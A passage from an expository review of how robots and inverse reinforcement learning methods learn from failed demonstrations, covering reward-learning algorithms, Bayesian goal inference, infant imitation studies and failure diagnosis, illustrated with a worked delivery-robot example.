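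Shiarlis and colleagues describe their problem as convex, which would mean the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Whether the objective above is convex depends on λ. Substituting v = z/λ turns the last two terms into a bonus of ‖z‖²/(2λ), which grows with distance from the failures in either direction.

In the side-door example, suppose the robot makes a single choice, crossing the wet floor with probability p, and the failures crossed it on 80 percent of runs. Without the success weights, the objective is the entropy of the choice plus (p − 0.8)²/(2λ). With λ = 2, it has a single peak at p = 0.46. Lowering λ to 0.5 moves the peak to 0.25, as intended. But at λ = 0.05 there are two peaks, one where the robot hardly ever crosses and one where it crosses on 96 percent of trips. Both differ from the failures' rate of 80 percent. For this choice, the problem is guaranteed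 to be convex only if λ is at least 0.25.

Lowering λ gradually also helps here, since a policy tends to stay on the side of the failures where it begins, and if that is the wrong side, it gets pushed further the wrong way.

### Failures are not the opposite of success

The flagged runs suit the method because they did the task well and differed from good runs in one respect. Failed attempts are harder for it to handle. The runs that stopped short of the desk stayed on dry floor and delivered nothing, so suppose they average (0, 0, 0.5). The table shows the failure weights for the same policy, still with λ = 2.

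| Failure set | Average features | Failure weights |
|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged as unsafe | (0.9, 0.8, 0.5) | (0, −0.25, 0) |
| Runs that stopped short | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0.45, 0.15, 0) |
| Equal mix of both | (0.45, 0.4, 0.5) | (0.225, −0.05, 0) |

The runs that stopped short raise the reward for reaching the desk, as they should. They also raise the reward for crossing wet floor, because the operators in those runs carefully avoided wet floor. Pooling the two kinds of failure cuts the wet-floor penalty to a fifth. Given enough training, the success weights can correct this from starting points they cover, but the robot may learn to prefer the lobby when it starts from the side door. Users of the method should at least sort failures by kind before averaging them.

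Averaging can also hide what failures have in common. Suppose a fourth feature records where the robot stopped, from −1 for a metre left of the desk to +1 for a metre right of it. Equal numbers of misses to the left and right average 0, which is the position of the desk itself, so a bonus for distance from that average pushes the robot away from its goal. A policy that tends to stop slightly to the left, for example, gets a reward for stopping further left.

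Some methods therefore search close to failed attempts, as Grollman and Billard recommend. In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems* (2013), a robot learned to play ping pong from people's failed attempts. Its algorithm made exact repeats of a failure unlikely but generated new attempts close to it. The robot learned faster than with a random search, particularly when there were more dimensions to search, and became more reliable than any of the demonstrators. It would have done badly if it had tried to be as unlike them as possible. Other methods go further and infer the intended goal.

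The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. A person's failed attempt is mostly right, and a learner should keep what was right and change only the error. Feature averages can separate the two only if the designer has included a feature for the error. Without a feature for wet floor, the flagged runs look identical to ordinary ones in the other two features, so the gap is zero and the learner gains nothing from the failures.

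### Learning the features

Pan and colleagues replaced the hand-chosen features with a neural network that takes an image of the state as input. The network's final layer outputs the reward learned from the successes. The layer before it outputs a list of numbers, which the method uses as the features for the failure weights. The total reward is the sum of the two parts, and λ shrinks during training as before.

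The failures in this system are the learner's own. A person divides a task into subgoals, such as the exit of a room or the spot where a car must turn before parking. If the learner doesn't reach a subgoal within the minimum number of steps plus some allowance, the system adds that attempt to the failure set and the person demonstrates that part of the task.

Pan and colleagues tested this on three grid mazes, up to 32 by 32 squares, and on a parking task with about 5,000 states. A person picked the subgoals, and a shortest-path algorithm generated the demonstrations. Overall, the learner needed fewer demonstrated steps than three alternatives: ordinary maximum entropy learning, a version with no subgoals and a version with random subgoals. None of these comparisons removes only the failure data, so they are evidence for choosing good subgoals but don't show what the failures contributed.

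Another weakness is that the network learns only from the gap between the policy's visits and the successful demonstrations. The failures only put weights on features the network already has, so training does little to develop a feature for a hazard that appears only in failures.

### Halfspaces of rewards

In *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Li, Zhang and colleagues compare individual choices instead of averages. If a demonstrator chose the best action in some state, that action's expected features must score at least as high under the true reward weights as those of any alternative. Each comparison restricts the weights to a halfspace.

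At the turn into the lobby, the delivery robot can save 6 steps by crossing wet floor. Let w₁ be the reward for each step saved and w₂ the reward for wet floor, which is presumably negative. A run that takes the corridor implies

6w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0

so the wet floor must be at least as bad as six extra steps. A run that crosses the lobby implies the opposite. Several comparisons together leave a wedge of weights that are consistent with all of them.

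At each state in the successful runs, Xie and colleagues compare the halfspaces implied by the demonstrator's actions with those implied by the current policy's actions, and score how similar their directions are. They do the same for the failed runs and subtract this score from the first. Rewards with a large difference become more probable, so the method does not simply rule out the wedge that fits the failures. It then samples reward weights according to their probability, and a neural network learns the features along with the policy.

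The probability formula also contains the usual Bayesian term, which makes a reward more probable if the demonstrated actions are valuable under it. This term covers the failed runs as well as the successful ones, so a failed run counts partly as a good example. Xie and colleagues justify this by noting that their demonstrators genuinely tried to grasp an object, and that a failed grasp usually differed from a successful one only in the last few steps, where the fingers landed slightly out of place.

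Participants used virtual-reality controllers to operate a simulated two-armed robot, and a physics engine determined whether each grasp held. They made 87 successful and 33 failed attempts with cuboids, and 76 successful and 44 failed attempts with mugs. Xie and colleagues report a significant improvement over existing methods, measured by a "true" reward that they define as 0.02 for states in the region where successful grasps ended, 0.01 for a region built from other recorded states, and −0.01 everywhere else. A method can therefore score well by staying where the demonstrators went, without necessarily holding the object.

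Early in training, the difference between the two similarity scores fluctuates around zero and can misdirect learning. Xie and colleagues add a second term that, by the end of training, cancels the first whenever the difference is negative. The method then falls back to ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, as they describe, but it still includes the failed runs as examples of good behaviour.

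### Rewards for being unlike failures

*On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) uses a *discriminator*, a classifier trained to tell two sets of data apart, instead of averages or halfspaces. The discriminator measures how much the learner's behaviour differs from recorded failures, and the learner receives this difference as a reward. Wu and Cao designed the method for tasks with *sparse* rewards, where the learner gets no reward until it succeeds, so most early attempts provide no guidance. Rewarding the difference from failures gives the learner frequent feedback. The method performed competitively with existing ones.

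Rewarding distance from failures seems most useful before the learner has any successes to imitate. It keeps the learner from repeating what has already failed, but behavior can differ from the failures in many ways that don't help. If every failed delivery stopped short of the desk, a robot spinning in a corner would differ greatly from the failures but be no closer to delivering the parcel. The reward for completing the task has to correct this. UNIQ, an offline learning method, also rewards distance from bad data, measured between visitation distributions.

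Most of a failed run may be fine, which is a problem for all of these comparisons. *Learning Better Rewards by Understanding Failure Over Time* addresses this with TW-CRL, a method that gives later states more weight in both successful and failed runs, because later states in a failed run are more likely to reflect a mistake that the learner could not undo. This works for a gripper that drops an object or a robot that falls over, but it works badly for the skidding runs. The robot carried on to the desk after the skid, so the method would penalize the good delivery most.

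### What imperfect demonstrators can prove

None of the methods above is guaranteed to recover the right reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, prove some guarantees for learning from people who are all imperfect. They keep the whole set of rewards that fit the evidence, known as the *feasible reward set*, rather than looking for a single reward.

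Each demonstrator k has a visitation distribution dₖ and a declared bound εₖ on how far they fall short of the best possible policy. A reward r stays in the set if, for every demonstrator,

max over d of (r · d) − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ

where r · d is the reward of each state-action pair times how often d visits it, added up. To make the bounds comparable, Kim and colleagues scale the rewards so that they are never negative and sum to 1 over all pairs. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set. It is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's bound is smaller than the share of their visits that goes to new pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered. If the old runs cover 40 pairs and a new operator spends 30 percent of the time on others, a bound below 0.0075 is enough.

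Kim and colleagues measure how wrong the surviving rewards can be by how far the truly best policy falls short under the worst of them. One theorem limits this error by how close the demonstrators, or a mixture of them, come to the best policy. If a demonstrator's visits differ from the best policy's by 0.1 in total and the demonstrator's bound is 0.02, the error is at most 0.12.

Another theorem requires the demonstrators to be varied enough that, for every seriously wrong reward, at least one of them rules it out, but none of them has to be close to optimal. Under some correct reward, that demonstrator must fall short of the best policy by almost exactly their declared bound. Moving from the correct reward to the wrong one must then help the best policy more than it helps the demonstrator, which pushes the demonstrator's shortfall past the bound and so rules out the wrong reward.

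Kim and colleagues also construct datasets on which a maximum entropy method and a method based on ranking demonstrators have a fixed error, even though the error bound for the feasible set is arbitrarily small. Maximum entropy methods tend to give high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes. Experiments in a grid world and in fine-tuning language models agree with the theory.

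These results apply to demonstrators who are bad by at most a known amount, whereas a negative demonstration is usually known to be at least somewhat bad. This difference matters because a reward under which a demonstrator's behaviour is perfect always satisfies that demonstrator's own constraint. Demonstrations from an operator who always crosses the lobby can therefore never rule out the reward that makes crossing best, however large the declared bound. Only demonstrations from other operators can rule it out. If an operator is known only to be terrible, the bound is 1 and the constraint rules out no rewards.

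The proofs rely on linear constraints, so they no longer apply if the missing constraint is added, that a failure must fall short by at least some amount. The rewards that satisfy this constraint generally don't form a convex set, because a run can be bad in many separate ways.

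## Inferring the goal behind a failed attempt

A learner that can infer the demonstrator's goal from a failed attempt learns what to aim for as well as what to avoid. Children can do something like this before they can say much, although psychologists disagree about how.

### Infants who finish what an adult could not

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) gave forty 18-month-olds five toys built for the study, including a dumbbell whose halves came apart with a firm pull and a nylon loop that fitted over a prong. Ten children watched an adult complete the act with each toy three times. Another ten watched him try three times and fail. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, and the loop dropped to the left of the prong, then to the right, then below it. Ten more watched him handle the toys without attempting the acts, and the last ten saw no demonstration. Each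 child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

The children who had seen only failed attempts completed 80 percent of the acts, and those who had seen the acts done properly completed 76 percent. The rate was 20 percent when the adult had only handled the objects and 24 percent when there was no demonstration. The children therefore learned about as much from three failed attempts as from three successful ones. The adult was only pretending to fail, so staged failures can reveal a goal if they come close enough to achieving it.

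To test whether the movements alone suggested what to do, Meltzoff built a device with pincers that gripped the dumbbell, pulled outward and slipped off, much as the adult's fingers had. Sixty more children watched either a person or the device, and both groups were equally attentive. Afterwards, 60 percent of those who watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 percent of those who watched the device. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people, but not inanimate objects, in terms of goals.

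However, a loop lying next to a prong is already a strong hint about what to do with them. Psychologists call an action that an object makes possible an *affordance*. In *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) used copies of Meltzoff's toys and two new conditions to test whether affordances could explain his result. In one, a screen hid the adult's actions, so infants saw each toy only before and after the completed act. In the other, the adult held the two parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds and then put them back. The dumbbell is a single piece, so the adult held it still. The table gives the percentage of acts that infants completed within 20 seconds, with the percentage completed as a first action in brackets.

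| What the children saw | Meltzoff, 18 months | Huang and colleagues, 19 months | Huang and colleagues, 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed act | 76 | 76 (60) | 70 (62) |
| Failed attempts | 80 | 54 (32) | 44 (24) |
| Toy before and after, action hidden | – | 48 (26) | 39 (16) |
| Parts held close together | – | – | 48 (28) |
| Handling without the act | 20 | 25 (12) | – |
| No demonstration | 24 | – | – |

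Infants who saw failed attempts did not do significantly better than infants in either new condition. They were also much less likely than infants who had seen the completed act to perform it as their first action. Huang and colleagues argue that an infant who had inferred the goal would complete the act right away. They suggest that the demonstrations drew attention to the right parts of the toys, and the infants discovered the rest by playing.

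That reading is simpler, but the comparisons don't rule out Meltzoff's. Each group had only ten infants, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The infants in the screen condition also saw the finished result, which a failed attempt doesn't show. The completed act may have produced more immediate successes because only it showed both what the adult wanted to do and how to do it.

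Huang and Charman (2005), in *Gradations of emulation learning in infants' imitation of actions on objects*, blocked the adult out of videos of failed attempts, so that the toys seemed to move by themselves. Infants of 17 months completed about as many acts after these videos as after a full demonstration. The dumbbell was an exception, because no infant pulled it apart as a first action. It stays in one piece throughout a failed attempt, so its movement doesn't show that it has two halves. Meltzoff's comparison of a person with a device used only the dumbbell, so the two sets of findings are fairly consistent. Seeing objects move can be enough when the movement shows where a part might go, but when it doesn't, it helps to see a person pulling.

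Other experiments are harder to explain by the objects alone. Huang and Charman describe a 1998 study by Carpenter and colleagues in which 16-month-olds saw two actions with the same outcome. An adult said "There!" after one and "Whoops!" after the other, and the infants tended to copy the one that sounded intended. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* measures how long infants look at events, without asking them to do anything. Infants of 10 and 12 months recognised that a reach was directed at a goal even when it failed.

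Whether 12-month-olds complete an act they have seen fail depends partly on the toys used. In 1999, Bellagamba and Tomasello replicated Meltzoff's result with 18-month-olds but found that 12-month-olds seldom completed an act after seeing it fail. *12‐Month‐Olds Produce Others' Intended but Unfulfilled Acts* (Nielsen, 2009) used toys whose possible outcomes were easier to see, and 12-month-olds completed the acts as often after seeing them fail as after seeing them succeed.

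### Planners that make mistakes

Bayes' rule has room for both explanations. If g is a possible goal and a is the observed sequence of actions, then

P(g | a) ∝ P(g) · P(a | g)

The prior P(g) is how plausible the goal g was before anyone acted. A loop next to a prong, for example, raises the prior for goals such as hanging the loop on the prong. The likelihood P(a | g) is the probability that a person with goal g would take action a. Computing it requires a model of how people plan, and a poor model can make a failed attempt look like a successful attempt at something else.

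A common choice is the *Boltzmann model*, in which a person chooses each action with probability

P(a | s) ∝ exp(α Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s, and a larger α means fewer slips. The person in this model works out the consequences of every option before acting. They may press the wrong button occasionally, but they never lock themselves out of the house because they forgot to think about the keys.

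Suppose the delivery robot is equally likely to be going to the reception desk or a mail room. Its battery holds enough charge to reach the mail room but not the desk, and there is a charger by the loading door. The operator sets off without charging the robot and drives it past the turning to the mail room, and it runs out of power a few metres short of the desk. The corridor is too narrow to turn around in, so the operator's only two choices are whether to charge before leaving and whether to take the turning.

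Start with a planner who thinks of everything but slips on 1 percent of choices. If the goal is the desk, such a planner skips the charger with probability 0.01. The desk is then out of reach, so neither direction is better and the planner drives past the turning with probability 0.5. If the goal is the mail room, the planner skips the charger with probability 0.99 and misses the turning with probability 0.01. The likelihoods are

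P(run | desk) = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

P(run | mail room) = 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01

so the mail room comes out about twice as likely as the desk, although the robot drove past it. With no slips at all, both likelihoods would be zero and the run would be impossible.

Now suppose that 40 percent of operators forget about the battery and simply head for their destination. For the desk, the likelihood becomes

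P(run | desk) = 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.395

The likelihood for the mail room doesn't change, because forgetting the battery makes no difference on that trip. The table shows the probability that the operator was going to the desk.

| Observed so far | Planner who only slips | Planner who may forget the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Skipped the charger | 1% | 29% |
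| Drove past the mail room turning | 34% | 98% |

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a general model of such short-sighted planning. The planner explores possible future states until it has used up a limited budget, acts on the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. The budget is random, with very short and very long searches unlikely. At each step of the search, the planner chooses the next state s to explore with probability proportional to

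exp(−f(s, g)/γ)

Here f is the cost of reaching s plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. In a maze where gems lie behind locked doors, the estimate can ignore the doors. A planner with a small search budget may then use its only key on the nearest door and find a second locked door behind it.

Their algorithm infers a goal by keeping a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. When it observes a new action, it extends only the plans that have run out or no longer match, and gives more weight to guesses that predicted the action. It drops poor guesses and sometimes tries a new goal, or a new plan starting near the point where the old one went wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method was more accurate than standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which has to solve the whole task for every candidate goal in advance.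 It often used orders of magnitude less computation, and it could infer goals from runs that ended in irreversible failure.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, added two kinds of error. Planners can temporarily confuse their goal with a similar one, and they can carry out an action they did not plan. They compared the model's inferences with those of people who watched recordings of an agent and chose its most likely goal at several points. In one recording from the gem maze, the agent wastes a key and can no longer reach the red gem. Both the people and the model identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the agent opened the first door, though the people could tell the agent would never reach it. The Boltzmann model shifted at that moment from the red gem toward a yellow one, the only gem the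 agent could still reach without keys.

Across 16 recordings of the maze, the model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people, higher than any alternative. It did slightly worse than simpler models on recordings where the agent just took a few wrong steps, but those models did much worse on bad plans. In the second task, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Once it had stacked all four letters as "paer", people inferred that it was trying to spell "pear".

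Alanqary and colleagues designed the recordings to contain the kinds of mistake that their model covers, and tuned every model to the same human judgements they used to score it. Their checks suggest that overfitting does not explain the result. But the correlation measures how people interpret mistakes and doesn't show how often robot operators make them. A learner that sets the 40 percent in the battery example too high will treat deliberate behaviour as a mistake.

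Both models also infer the goal from a short list, and the result depends on which goals the list includes. Any failed attempt would be a complete success if the goal were to do exactly what happened. Suppose the list includes a third goal, leaving the robot where it stopped. The operator's run then has a likelihood of about 0.98 under that goal. If all three goals are equally likely in advance, the third has a posterior probability of 71 percent and the desk has 29 percent. If leaving the robot in a corridor has a more reasonable prior of 2 percent, with the rest split equally between the other two goals, the desk's posterior probability is 89 percent.

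Repeated failures also help to identify the goal. If three runs stop in three different places, the goal of reaching the desk explains all three, while the goal of leaving the robot at the first place explains only one. Meltzoff's adult missed the prong in a different direction each time, which gave the children the same kind of evidence.

### Robots taught only by failures

Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, use several failed attempts to generate a new one. They cite Meltzoff as an inspiration, but their robot has no list of goals. They assume that people make a real effort and try to correct their mistakes, so the parts of a movement that are similar in every attempt are probably right, and the parts that differ are probably wrong in all of them.

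The robot first fits a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of several bell curves, to the joint positions and velocities in the failed attempts. For any position, the mixture gives a probability distribution over velocities. A robot learning from successful demonstrations would move at the average velocity, treating the differences between demonstrations as noise around a correct movement. When the demonstrations are failures, the average velocity may instead reproduce a typical mistake.

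Grollman and Billard therefore replace each bell curve with a *Donut distribution*, which subtracts a narrow bell curve from a wide one. For a single joint at full exploration, the density of a velocity v is

p(v) = 2 N(v; m, s²) − N(v; m, s²/4)

where m is the average velocity in the attempts and N(v; m, s²) is a bell curve centred on m with standard deviation s. At v = m the two terms cancel, so the density is zero. It rises to a peak 0.96s on either side and then falls away. With two joints the peaks form a ring, which is where the name comes from. The robot moves at a velocity where the density of the whole mixture peaks, so it avoids the attempts but stays near them.

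The size of the hole depends on how much the demonstrators disagreed. If V is the variance of their velocities at a given position, the exploration level is

ε = 1 − 1/(1 + V)

With a variance of 0.1, ε is 0.09 and the robot does nearly what the people did. With a variance of 9, ε is 0.9 and the robot moves well away from what they did. The value of ε therefore depends on the units, because the same movements have a variance a million times larger in millimetres per second than in metres per second.

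Agreement between demonstrations isn't always a sign of success. If a pillar blocks the camera and every operator stops the delivery robot two metres short of the desk, the method will treat the stopping point as correct. It will also explore parts of the movement where differences between operators are harmless.

If one person pushes too gently and another too hard, the solution lies between their attempts, and the average might work. Grollman and Billard call an even spread of failures around success "a very strong assumption", and require only that the solution be somewhere near the attempts. But if the failures do lie on both sides of the solution and a single bell curve covers them all, the hole will fall on the solution. The method may recover, because each failed trial adds to the data and changes the shape of the mixture.

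They tested the method on two tasks, each with a single moving joint. In FlipUp, a robot arm strikes a foam block from below so that it lands standing on end. The block falls back if the arm moves too slowly and topples over if it moves too fast. In Basket, the arm fires a ball from a catapult into a basket on the wall. The robot began with two failed demonstrations and kept trying until it succeeded. The table shows the average number of trials this took, with standard deviations where Grollman and Billard report them.

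| Learner | FlipUp | Basket |
|---|---|---|
| Donut, no reward | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Donut, with a reward for near misses | 4.3 ± 0.5 | 7.7 ± 0.6 |
| PoWER, with the same reward | 4.6 ± 2.2 | 11.0 ± 5.3 |
| People | 5.2 ± 3.1 | 3.5 ± 1.7 |

PoWER is an existing method that averages the settings from earlier attempts, giving more weight to those with higher rewards, and adds random noise. The Donut method was about as fast as PoWER on FlipUp without needing the reward, and it varied much less, probably because it explored only where the demonstrators had disagreed. These results come from ten sets of demonstrations for FlipUp and only three for Basket. They are based on the number of trials up to the first success, which is little evidence of how reliably the robot can repeat it.

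A robot with more joints soon reaches positions that no demonstration covered, where the mixture is a poor guide. Grollman and Billard therefore placed the holes over the settings of a whole attempt instead of over velocities. In a simulated game of mini-golf, the settings were the position of the ball and the speed and angle of the shot. They also used an abstract search task with a single correct answer, and collected failed attempts from six people.

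On the harder versions, avoiding the failures was unreliable and sometimes made the search much slower. For one person's data, a search near the attempts took 13,000 trials on average, and adding holes of a fixed size raised this to about 274,000. The best method overall searched around the person's last attempt. Grollman and Billard conclude that people improve as they go and are good guides, but say they had not found the right way to use the earlier failures. They suggest asking a person whether each new trial is better or worse than the one before.

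Part of the problem is that a failure rules out very little in a large space. If a task has one setting with ten possible values, two failures eliminate a fifth of the options. With four such settings there are 10,000 combinations, and two failures eliminate only 0.02% of them. Failures are useful in a large space because they suggest a direction to move in, and excluding the area around each one doesn't capture that direction.

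### Failures alongside successes

Successful demonstrations can show the learner what to aim for. *Ergodic imitation* (Kalinowska, Prabhakar et al., 2021) describes a task by how much time a robot should spend in each region of its state space. A movement is *ergodic* with respect to this description if it spends the right proportion of its time in every region. The learner adds up the time spent in each region in the good demonstrations and subtracts the time spent there in the bad ones. A controller then looks for movements that match the result as closely as possible. The method represents each pattern of visits as a combination of smooth waves, described by a list of Fourier coefficients, because these are easy to add and subtract.

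Suppose safe deliveries spend 70 percent of their time in the corridor and 30 percent at the desk, while runs that stopped short spend all their time in the corridor. Subtracting half of the failed pattern leaves 0.2 for the corridor and 0.3 for the desk, which strengthens the goal because the robot should now spend 60 percent of its time at the desk. Now suppose runs that skidded spend 70 percent of their time in the lobby and 30 percent at the desk. Subtracting half of that pattern gives the lobby a negative weight but also halves the weight on the desk.

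Kalinowska and colleagues tested the method with recordings of 24 novices trying to swing up and balance a pole on a simulated moving cart. For each person, they combined three of the best attempts with three early failures. The controller kept the pole up longer than one trained on good attempts alone, and longer than the novices had. One controller learned to raise the pole from three failures and no successes, though it took about 20 seconds. That probably worked because nearly every moment of a failed attempt at this task is far from where a good run should be, which isn't true of most tasks.

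The combined sets in the pole experiment had six demonstrations, while Kalinowska and colleagues' example of learning from good attempts alone used three, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra data. A fairer comparison is a simulated task in which a robot arm had to wipe a table without coming too close to an object on it. Five good demonstrations led to occasional collisions. Three good and two bad ones led to none in ten trials, with a median success rate of 100 percent. Two bad ones alone led to very few collisions but left much of the table unwiped.

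More recent robot policies often receive the goal as a written instruction, so a failed run no longer has to reveal it. What the run can still teach is which actions made success less likely. The robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025), in *A VLA That Learns From Experience*, introduced a method called RECAP that uses failed runs in this way. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns camera images and an instruction into movements.)

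RECAP gives each run a score that falls with every step and falls sharply if the run fails. A neural network learns to predict the score from the current situation. RECAP compares these predictions with what happened and labels each action "good" or "bad" according to whether it turned out better or worse than expected. The policy then learns to imitate all the actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the "good" label. The policy can therefore learn from a bad action without moving as far away from it as possible, and good actions within a failed run can still count as good.

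Physical Intelligence tested the method on tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, it more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Those gains also depended on the robots' successful practice runs and on human corrections, so they don't measure the value of the failed runs alone.

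## Working out why a demonstration failed

RECAP's "bad" label doesn't record why an action turned out worse than expected, but what the learner should take from the failure depends on the reason. If the operator's strategy was wrong, the learner should drop it. If the strategy was sound but the operator carried it out badly, the learner should keep it and practise. If the run broke a safety constraint, the learner should look for another route to the same goal.

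Suppose the delivery robot fell over in the lobby while turning toward the desk. The operator may have planned to take the turn at full speed, which can tip the robot on any floor. The operator may have planned to slow down but braked too late. Or the operator may have driven well, but on a wet floor where the robot should not have been.

A learner that mistakes late braking for a bad plan gives up a turn it could have made. If it mistakes the full-speed plan for a slip in execution, it will practise the plan and keep falling. If it treats crossing the wet floor as a matter of skill, it may get better at crossing it and break the rule more often. If it blames the strategy when the problem was the wet floor, it may drop the slow, careful turn, which was the best part of the run.

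### Three hidden causes

Bayes' rule applies here much as it does to goals. If c is one of the three causes, then

P(c | run) ∝ P(c) · P(run | c)

Models of fallible planners can supply some of the likelihoods. In this example, each lobby run has at most one of the three faults, and a run ends in a fall only if it has one of them.

| Cause | Share of lobby runs | Chance of a fall | Product | Probability after a fall |
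|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong strategy (full speed planned) | 2% | 40% | 0.008 | 44% |
| Bad execution (late braking) | 8% | 5% | 0.004 | 22% |
| Broken constraint (wet floor) | 60% | 1% | 0.006 | 33% |

The full-speed plan is the rarest fault, but it is the most likely explanation because it so often ends in a fall. A learner that assumed this explanation would still be wrong more often than right. The learner needs another observation, and the table lists three that would help. The second column gives the chance of each observation if the cause was strategy, execution or constraint, in that order.

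| Further observation | Chance under each cause | Strategy | Execution | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat: the same operator takes the turn at full speed again | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 84% | 9% | 7% |
| Correction: the operator redoes the turn, braking earlier | 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Second demonstrator: a careful operator skids there minutes later | 0.02, 0.02, 0.5 | 5% | 2% | 93% |

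Repeating the demonstration is a good test of the strategy because people usually stick to a plan, while most slips don't recur. A second demonstrator helps test whether the floor was at fault, because the plan and the execution change while the floor stays the same. The correction is the weakest evidence of the three, since an operator whose plan was wrong may also have learned from the fall.

When the demonstrator is a robot policy, researchers can replace one part of it and see what changes. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark of how well robots follow instructions, did this with the policy DM0.5. The test used three scenes with ten starting states each, and DM0.5 alone did not complete the full set of instructions from any of them. When a separate vision-language agent chose the target and DM0.5 only moved the arm, the combined system followed all the instructions from 7, 6 and 3 of the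 ten states in the three scenes. Choosing the wrong target therefore explains many of the failures in the first two scenes but fewer in the third. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) diagnoses failures to decide which part of a robot system to fix, then tracks how the remaining failures shift.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

If each demonstrator provides many runs, a learner can estimate how that person tends to go wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) uses demonstrations labelled only with who gave them. In its model, the true reward has weights θ, but demonstrator i follows the Boltzmann model under a reward with weights θ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a personal bias. Each demonstrator also has a personal precision βᵢ, which replaces α. A large bias corresponds roughly to a wrong strategy, and a low precision to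 bad execution.

For each demonstrator, the learner fits a policy by matching average features, as in maximum entropy learning, and adjusts εᵢ to close the gap between the policy's averages and the demonstrator's. It adjusts θ using the gaps of all the demonstrators, giving more weight to precise demonstrators. It raises βᵢ if the demonstrator's real runs earn more than the fitted policy under the demonstrator's own reward, and lowers it if they earn less.

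We can infer only the product βᵢ(θ + εᵢ) from the runs, so several explanations can fit equally well. Suppose the two features are reaching the desk and crossing wet floor, and the products for three operators are (4, −4), (1, −1) and (2, 0). One explanation is that the true weights are (2, −2), the first operator is precise, the second is clumsy, and the third wrongly ignores wet floor. Another is that the true weights are (2, 0) and the first two operators are needlessly afraid of wet floor. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large biases, which favours the first explanation because it needs only one biased operator. If most operators wrongly ignored wet floor, the penalty would favour the wrong explanation. They give no guarantee that the method finds the true reward.

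In a grid world with simulated demonstrators, the method's policies did 30 percent better on average than those of ordinary maximum entropy learning. The advantage was greatest when demonstrators were precise but biased. In a simulated lunar landing task with biased, imprecise demonstrators, the offline version earned 1.34 times the return of the best demonstrator, compared with 0.81 times for the same learner without the bias and precision terms. The two performed about equally with clean demonstrations. Beliaev and Pedarsani did not check whether the estimated rewards were right outside the grid world, so these results provide little evidence of how often the method identifies the correct cause.

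### Keeping the good parts of a bad run

The delivery robot's run was fine until the last turn. In *Good in Bad (GiB)*, Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026) try to keep the good parts of such runs without any quality labels. Their input is a set of runs with camera images, robot states and actions, and they assume that good runs outnumber bad ones. A script splits each run into subtasks using cues such as the gripper opening.

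A neural network first learns to represent each state as a list of numbers z, and gives a low weight to runs whose actions, path or end point disagree with the majority. For each subtask, the method then computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of z over the runs it has kept. It scores every step of every run, including the rejected ones, by the *Mahalanobis distance*

d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

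which measures how far a state is from the mean relative to the usual spread in that direction. The method averages d over each subtask and discards the subtasks with the highest scores. The user has to choose how many to discard.

One expert and five people without a technical background provided the runs for four simulated tasks. Policies trained on the filtered data succeeded 73 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those trained on all the data and 71 percent for those trained after removing every run known to be bad. On a real robot that had to put a toy-sized load in a drawer and close it, the success rate was 70 percent, compared with 45 percent for a filter that discards whole runs.

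The real-robot result is hard to interpret. Training on only the 40 good runs scored 15 percent, no better than training on everything. Yet the filter that discards whole runs should have left much the same data. Chance in training or testing probably accounts for part of the difference. Two of the researchers also recorded these runs, imitating common mistakes.

The method finds unusual segments, which aren't always wrong. In one coffee-making run, the score peaked when the robot nudged a fallen pod upright, a useful recovery that was rare in the data. If most of the delivery robot's operators crossed the lobby, the method might discard the safe corridor segments.

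### Motions the robot cannot copy

A motion can also work for a person and fail on the robot because their bodies differ. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, address this for people who demonstrate with a handheld gripper. The input is the gripper's recorded path, along with data from the robot following random paths. One model, trained on the robot data, predicts the command needed to get from each recorded pose to the next. A second predicts where that command would actually take the robot. The feasibility of a step is

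f = (1/6) Σ exp(−|p̂ − p| / σ)

where the sum runs over three position and three rotation components, p̂ is the predicted value and p the demonstrated one. The scale σ sets how strict the score is, so an error of σ in every component gives 0.37. Training ignores steps that score below 0.7, and drops the whole demonstration if ten in a row do.

Demonstrators also received feedback from a colour-coded display after each attempt, a vibrating handle during it, or both. Fifteen people took part, five for each type of feedback. The table shows how often the resulting robot policies succeeded.

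| Feedback | Inserting a peg | Tracing a circle |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no feasibility filter | 0% | 27% |
| Display | 78% | 60% |
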